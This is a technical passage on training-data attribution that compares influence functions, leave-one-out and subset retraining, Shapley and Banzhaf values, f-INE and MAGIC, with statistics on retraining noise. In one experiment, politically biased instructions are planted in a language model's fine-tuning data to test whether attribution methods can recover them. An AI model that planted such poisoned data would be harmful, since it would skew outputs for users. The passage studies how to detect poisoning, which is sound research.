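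The comparison between one step and full re-optimisation uses the inverse Hessian to represent a tiny change in an example's weight followed by training to the new minimum. The resulting ranking of examples is almost unrelated to the ranking from a single step. Methods that score examples by gradient dot products can therefore disagree completely with influence functions, even when both calculations are accurate. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that the two kinds of score were strongly correlated. Heavy damping could explain this, because it makes the inverse Hessian close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so influence scores become nearly proportional to gradient dot products.

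The choice between removing an example and adding weight to it mattered much less. If the training loss is an average, each of the 20,000 examples has a weight of 0.00005, so an added weight of 0.00001 equals adding a fifth of a copy of an example, and an added weight of 0.1 equals 2,000 copies. The rankings diverged only when the added weight was far larger than the weight of a single example. For one example in a convex model, influence functions and leave-one-out retraining measure almost the same thing, as Koh and Liang's results had suggested.

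Measuring a different quantity can therefore explain most of the disagreement between one-step methods and retraining, but very little of the disagreement between influence functions and retraining in a convex model. In networks, disagreement also comes from the many minima and from training that stops before convergence. Li and colleagues also tested a small network on CIFAR-10, re-optimising it locally after each change. The $\tau$ between removal and added weight was −0.05 for an added weight of 0.001 and 0.06 for an added weight of 0.1.

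After adjusting for the opposite directions of the two changes, the effects should mostly have had the same sign, but they did so only 5% and 11% of the time, compared with about half by chance. A likely explanation is that further training changed the predictions in the same way whichever example was altered, which is the non-convergence gap again.

### Telling the three explanations apart

Noise is the best-supported explanation for correlations near zero. In the concrete experiment, averaging over seeds removed most of the disagreement. A correlation of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, which could come from remaining noise, approximation error, or a difference between what the approximation and retraining measure. This evidence covers only one small network and one target.

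Approximation error seems to be a smaller problem in the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, but it can be severe elsewhere. The four-chairs example has no noise and a single best line, yet the influence function missed almost the whole effect of the small chair. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples, even in simple models, when there are many parameters relative to the number of examples.

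It is still unknown how much of the disagreement in large networks arises because the approximations estimate a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining. Measuring this would require comparing the proximal Bregman response with leave-one-out effects averaged over enough runs, which none of these experiments did.

A researcher can separate the explanations with three comparisons:

| Comparison | A low correlation points to |
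|---|---|
| Average leave-one-out effects from two separate groups of runs | A noisy reference |
| The estimate and an exact answer to its own question | A poor approximation |
| The estimate and average leave-one-out effects, corrected for noise | A different question, if the estimate passes the second comparison |

An influence function approximates the proximal Bregman response, which can be computed with only some further training from the finished weights. The influence estimate should also be averaged over several models trained on the full data, because it too varies between training runs.

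Suppose the leave-one-out effects from two groups of 100 runs have a correlation of 0.25. Even a perfect method would then have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ with either group. If the influence function has a correlation of 0.45, the corrected value is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and noise explains nearly all of the apparent failure. If it has a correlation of 0.1, the corrected value is only 0.2, and noise doesn't explain most of the failure. Comparing the influence function with the proximal Bregman response then shows whether it was computed inaccurately or estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. If the two groups have a correlation near zero, the experiment needs more runs to evaluate the method.

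Increasing the number of retraining runs gives a similar test. If noise is the only problem, the correlation between the approximations and the leave-one-out reference keeps rising towards 1. It levels off below 1 if the approximations are poor or estimate a different quantity.

For the largest models, probably only the comparison with the proximal Bregman response is feasible. Researchers have applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, which are too large to retrain hundreds of times for each removed example. Good agreement with the proximal Bregman response would show that the influence calculation is accurate, but not that removing an influential document before training would have changed the model's behaviour.

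## Retraining designs and measures that give a stronger signal

Subset retraining uses every run to estimate the influence of every example, whereas a leave-one-out run helps estimate the influence of only the example it omits. A researcher draws many random subsets of the training set, trains a model on each, and records each model's loss on the target. An example's score is the average loss of the models trained without it, minus the average loss of the models trained with it. The researcher reuses the same models to score every example, regrouping them by whether their subset included that example.

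### What 4,000 runs can measure

For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was therefore missing from about 1,200 runs and present in about 2,800. If the loss has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the standard error of an image's score is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{1200}+\frac{1}{2800}} \approx 0.035\,s.$$

If the same 4,000 runs were instead used to leave out each of 4,000 examples once, each estimate would depend on a single run without the example. Its standard error would be at least $s$, even with a perfect estimate of the full-data average. Reducing that error to $0.035\,s$ would take about 840 runs per example, or 3.4 million in total.

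A set of 4,000 subset runs can detect effects of about $0.1\,s$ under the earlier rule that an effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. When the outcome is either right or wrong, $s$ is at most 0.5, so the standard error is at most 1.7 percentage points. Feldman and Zhang's threshold for an influential pair is 15 points, or almost nine standard errors even at that maximum.

Keeping 70% of the data is a compromise. Larger subsets are closer to the full dataset, but leave fewer runs without any given example:

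| Share of the data in each subset | Runs without a given example, out of 4,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 0.032 s |
| 70% | 1,200 | 0.035 s |
| 90% | 400 | 0.053 s |
| 99% | 40 | 0.159 s |
| All but one of 4,000 examples | 1 | 1.000 s |

The last row is leave-one-out retraining, which is the least efficient version of the design.

### A larger spread and a smaller dataset

The $s$ in these formulas is larger than the training noise alone, because the models also differ in which other examples they trained on. For CIFAR-10, where Vary and colleagues measured a noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 on random halves, the differences between subsets make $s$ about 14% larger than the training noise. For the question-answering task, where the ratio was 0.19, these differences make $s$ 2.5 times as large as the training noise, so reaching a given precision takes about six times as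 many runs as training noise alone would require. That is still far fewer runs than testing the examples one at a time.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* treats training on random subsets as a randomised experiment. If only a few examples matter, its method can estimate Shapley values with fewer training runs than earlier methods. It can also score whole sources, such as all the data from one user or website, which often have larger effects than single examples.

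Subset retraining measures how much an example matters, on average, to a model trained on a random 70% of the data, rather than the effect of removing it from the full dataset. A typical effect is about 1.4 times as large in this setting, which makes it easier to detect, but examples with close copies can look more important than they are. Even so, Park and colleagues found that their attribution scores, averaged over models trained on different random subsets, predicted the effects of removing examples from the full CIFAR-10 training set.

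### How many models are enough

The number of models needed depends on the size of the effects. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 language models and found that the standard deviation of their estimates was already negligible with about 500. They note that earlier work had used 400. With 500 models, the standard error is about $0.09\,s$, which is small compared with the effects of 0.5 to 1.4 that their records had on themselves, but an effect below $0.25\,s$ would probably go undetected.

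Feldman and Zhang found that their estimates for influential pairs differed by less than 0.015 on average between two runs of the procedure. Networks with other architectures gave similar scores, especially if they were about as accurate.

A much faster version trains one network on all the data, then retrains only its last layer on each subset. This took 1/720 of the training time but did not work. Only 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The other layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed little of its effect.

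Subset retraining is no guarantee of useful rankings either. On boosted trees, it chose worse examples to remove than BoostIn did.

### Shapley, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values

An example's effect depends on how much other data the model has, so some researchers average it over datasets of different sizes. Let $U(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on subset $S$, and let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the average gain from adding example $i$ to $j-1$ of the others. Leave-one-out retraining measures only $\Delta_n(i)$, the gain when all the others are already there. A semivalue is a weighted average over all sizes:

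$$\phi(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\,\Delta_j(i), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j = 1.$$

Data Shapley, the method of Ghorbani and Zou, gives every size the same weight, $1/n$. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, let the user shift the weight with two parameters. Beta(1, 1) is the ordinary Shapley value, a larger first parameter favours small subsets, and a larger second parameter moves the result towards leave-one-out. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, use the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight. Since most subsets contain about half of the examples, nearly all the weight goes to medium sizes. With 1,000 examples, about 95% of subsets contain between 469 and 531. For a large dataset, the weights are:

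| Measure | Smallest tenth of sizes | Middle fifth | Largest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Data Shapley | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Beta(4, 1) | 34% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Beta(16, 1) | 81% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Data Banzhaf | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Kwon and Zou favour small subsets because the signal is stronger there. In simulations with 500 examples, the ratio of an example's average gain to its standard deviation generally fell as the subsets grew. They also flipped 10% of the labels in training sets of 200 and compared the gains from correctly and wrongly labelled examples. The gains of the two groups differed clearly in small subsets, but their confidence bands overlapped in every dataset once the subsets contained more than 150 examples. In their theory, the noise comes from which other examples are in the data, so the signal at full size can be weak even if training is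 deterministic.

Wang and Jia studied training noise by valuing CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the training seed. The average rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. With leave-one-out scores or Shapley values, fewer than 10% of the images that belonged in the top half of the ranking were ranked there in all five repetitions.

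To explain the difference, they define a safety margin. Suppose one example is better than another by at least $\tau$, on average, at every subset size. A method's safety margin is the smallest total disturbance of the performance scores that could reverse its ranking of them. With 20 examples, the margin is $\tau$ for leave-one-out, about $13\tau$ for Shapley and $512\tau$ for Banzhaf, which has the largest margin of any semivalue.

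These margins exaggerate the practical advantage because they assume the worst possible disturbance, such as one aimed entirely at the two runs that a leave-one-out comparison depends on. Ordinary training noise isn't targeted this way, and Wang and Jia acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the worst case. The calculation also uses the scores of all subsets, about a million for 20 examples. Nobody trains a model on every subset of a real dataset, so the precision in practice depends on the number of runs.

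Those runs can be used efficiently to estimate the Banzhaf value. If every example has an independent 50% chance of being in each subset, the average performance of models trained with an example, minus the average of those trained without it, estimates its Banzhaf value. This is a form of subset retraining, and the scores Meeus and colleagues calculated were in effect Banzhaf values based on the loss. Feldman and Zhang relate the half-size version of their method to the Shapley value, but they describe an average that weights all subsets equally, which is the Banzhaf value.

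Reusing the same subsets for every example cuts the number of runs by a factor of about $n$ compared with drawing separate subsets for each one. The same calculation works if every example has, for instance, a 70% chance of being in each subset, although Wang and Jia say that only the Banzhaf value allows this reuse. The calculation does not work for the Shapley value.

More stable rankings helped Wang and Jia find wrong labels, though not in every case. They flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets, trained neural networks, and flagged the lowest-valued 10% of examples. Leave-one-out had F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.17, while flagging at random would give about 0.1. Banzhaf beat leave-one-out on 12 datasets but was the best method on only six. On a fraud dataset, Shapley scored 0.65, Banzhaf 0.47 and leave-one-out 0.16. When they used the values to decide how often to train on each example,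 Banzhaf gave the most accurate model, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13 datasets.

Banzhaf rankings also depend less on how performance is measured. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compared them with Shapley and Beta(4, 1) rankings and found them the most stable on nearly every dataset. In the Titanic passenger data, examples' values were most consistent across performance measures at medium subset sizes, which are weighted most heavily in the Banzhaf calculation.

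Shapley and Banzhaf values average an example's effect over many possible datasets, so they suit questions such as how to divide a payment among data owners. They are less suitable for deciding whether to delete an example from one particular dataset, because the Shapley value gives the full dataset only $1/n$ of the weight and the Banzhaf value gives it practically none.

### Changes in the whole distribution

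All the measures so far compare averages. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead define distributional influence as the difference between two distributions of a model's output, one over training runs with the example and one over runs without it. The user chooses how to measure the difference. It can be the change in the mean, which is the expected leave-one-out effect apart from its sign, the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other. For two normal distributions with means $m_1, m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$, the version they use is

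$$W_2 = \sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2 + (s_1-s_2)^2}.$$

Suppose a target's loss averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Removing one example raises the average to 0.52 and leaves the spread unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance between the loss distributions before and after removal is 0.02. Removing another example leaves the average at 0.50 but doubles the standard deviation to 0.20, so the distance is 0.10. The first removal has the larger expected leave-one-out effect, but the second produces a Wasserstein distance five times as large.

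In a small regression problem, the most influential training point differed depending on whether influence was measured by the mean or by the Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, retraining without images that were predicted to have a large effect on the variance but little effect on the mean confirmed those predictions.

One study trained models on the full data with many seeds, then used unrolled differentiation to estimate how each model would have turned out without a given example. It compared these predicted outcomes with the original ones. When a subset of examples was removed from the concrete-strength data, the predicted outcomes were closer than the original outcomes to those of retrained models.

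Measuring distributional influence by retraining takes at least as many runs as measuring an average. About 20 runs on each side are enough to detect a doubling of the spread, but detecting a 1% change takes roughly 80,000. The Wasserstein distance also has no sign, so it can't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. The estimated distance will almost always be above zero, even for an example with no effect, because two finite sets of runs differ a little by chance.

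### Telling runs with and without an example apart

Panda and colleagues measure influence by how well a test can distinguish runs trained with an example from runs trained without it. They give a case where the average effect isn't enough to choose which of two harmful examples to remove. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing, so the average gain is also 0.1 points. Someone who plans to train once may prefer the certain gain, but someone who removes the second example, trains 20 models and keeps the best has an 88% chance of gaining the full point.

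Their measure, f-influence, is a curve that describes the whole comparison. A test can make two kinds of error. It can decide that the example was absent when it was present, which happens at a rate $\alpha$, or that it was present when it was absent, at a rate $\beta$. The curve gives the lowest possible $\beta$ for each $\alpha$. Curves for different examples can cross, so they don't always produce a ranking. If both sets of outcomes follow normal distributions with the same spread, however, one number is enough:

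$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. If the best test has error rates of 5% and 20%, $\mu$ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5.

Panda and colleagues argue that neural networks come close to this simple case because training consists of many small, similar steps. The curve for many combined steps approaches the normal one, by a result like the central limit theorem. If each of $k$ steps has an influence of $\mu$, the combined influence is at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$. For example, 100 steps with an influence of 0.2 each have a combined influence of at most 2.

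To avoid the hundreds of retrainings that measuring $\mu$ directly would take, they estimate it from a single training run with a method called f-INE:

1. At regular points in training, draw a random batch that includes the example (or group of examples) and another that doesn't.
2. For each batch, average the dot products between its examples' gradients and the target's gradient. This estimates how much a training step on the batch would lower the target's loss.
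3. Subtract a similar measurement from a second model trained alongside the first, to remove trends that the two share.
4. Compare the two sets of values at every possible threshold, calculate $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\mu$ for each, and keep the $\mu$ that is largest in size.

The model trains on the example throughout, so f-INE includes no run without that example. It measures spread across points in one run, while the definition concerns differences between runs. The method therefore assumes that measurements from successive points behave like independent samples, and that the influence of one step is a good guide to the influence of the whole run. Differences between starting weights, which can be a large part of training noise, affect the estimate only through the second model.

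The last step also favours large values. Suppose each set contains 100 measurements, and five in one set and one in the other lie beyond some threshold. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives a $\mu$ of 0.68.

For their main test, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, a set of instructions and answers. They added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden and, separately, 50 with answers biased on abortion. The biased data raised the rate of negative responses by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. They then ranked all the training examples with f-INE, using 100 checkpoints from each of three training runs, and with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models.

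The top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. Relative to their size, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between training runs. One mildly biased story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. LESS averages over checkpoints, and the story's average effect was close to zero, although the difference was large at a few checkpoints.

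The gain was much smaller for wrong labels. On MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE found about the same share of the wrong labels as TracIn and a larger share than influence functions. Finding planted examples doesn't show that f-INE's $\mu$ matches the one that repeated retraining would give. Even an exact $\mu$ wouldn't show the size of the change, since it measures influence relative to the noise. A change of 0.001 in the loss with a standard deviation of 0.0005 between runs has a $\mu$ of 2, and so does a change of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

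### Differentiating through a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ask how one particular model would have turned out with different data. They fix the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness, so that the dataset alone determines the model. They point out that when training is random, the squared error of any prediction has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

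Here $f$ is the outcome of one run and $\hat f$ is the prediction. A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. Holding the randomness fixed makes the second part zero, so a perfect prediction becomes possible.

MAGIC gives each training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the target's loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It starts from the target's gradient at the end of training and works back through the steps, adding up what each example contributed at each one, whereas unrolled differentiation follows one example forward through training. One backward pass covers every training example but only one target. To save memory, MAGIC stores a few states of the network and recalculates the others as needed.

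If the derivatives for two examples are −0.003 and +0.001, removing the first should raise the loss by 0.003, removing the second should lower it by 0.001, and removing both should raise it by 0.002. Ilyas and Engstrom used the linear datamodeling score to compare such predictions with actual retraining. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the changes in loss, not just their order. Its predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes well.

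Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with 500 targets:

| Model | Training seeds | Score with 1% removed | Score with 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Small language model, fine-tuned on children's stories | 4 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

These results are strong, but they come from removing about 500 images or 20 passages of text at a time. A derivative should be more accurate for a single example, though rounding errors also matter more because the effect is smaller.

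These results are consistent with the earlier experiments in which changing one weight slightly led to a very different network, because MAGIC needs smooth training. Training is smooth when small changes to the examples' weights don't change the derivative much, so doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training programs don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom say that a smooth variant is often possible but can take work to find.

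They also describe a simple workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This skips much of the early phase in which small changes grow most, but it leaves out any influence the examples had during that phase. Fine-tuning already starts from a trained network, which may be why the language model's scores were so high.

For one target, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The computation grows in proportion to the number of targets, while subset retraining can use the same models for all of them. Chen and colleagues reduce it by measuring a combination of targets in each backward pass and then estimating the scores for each target. With 50 passes for 500 targets, their best method for predicting the effects of removal scored 0.34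 on the images and 0.39 on the stories with 1% removed. Doubling the passes raised these scores to 0.45 and 0.55, still far below those from a separate pass for each target.

MAGIC by itself doesn't show what would happen with another seed. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging its predictions over several seeds to estimate the expected effect. With 20 seeds, this would take as much computation as 60 to 100 training runs for one target and score every training example. Differences in overall loss between seeds would no longer matter, so the only noise in the average would come from variation in the effect itself.

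The method can't do the same for boosted trees. Their training can easily be deterministic, but it isn't smooth, so a derivative can't predict that removing an example will reverse the ranking of two nearly tied splits.
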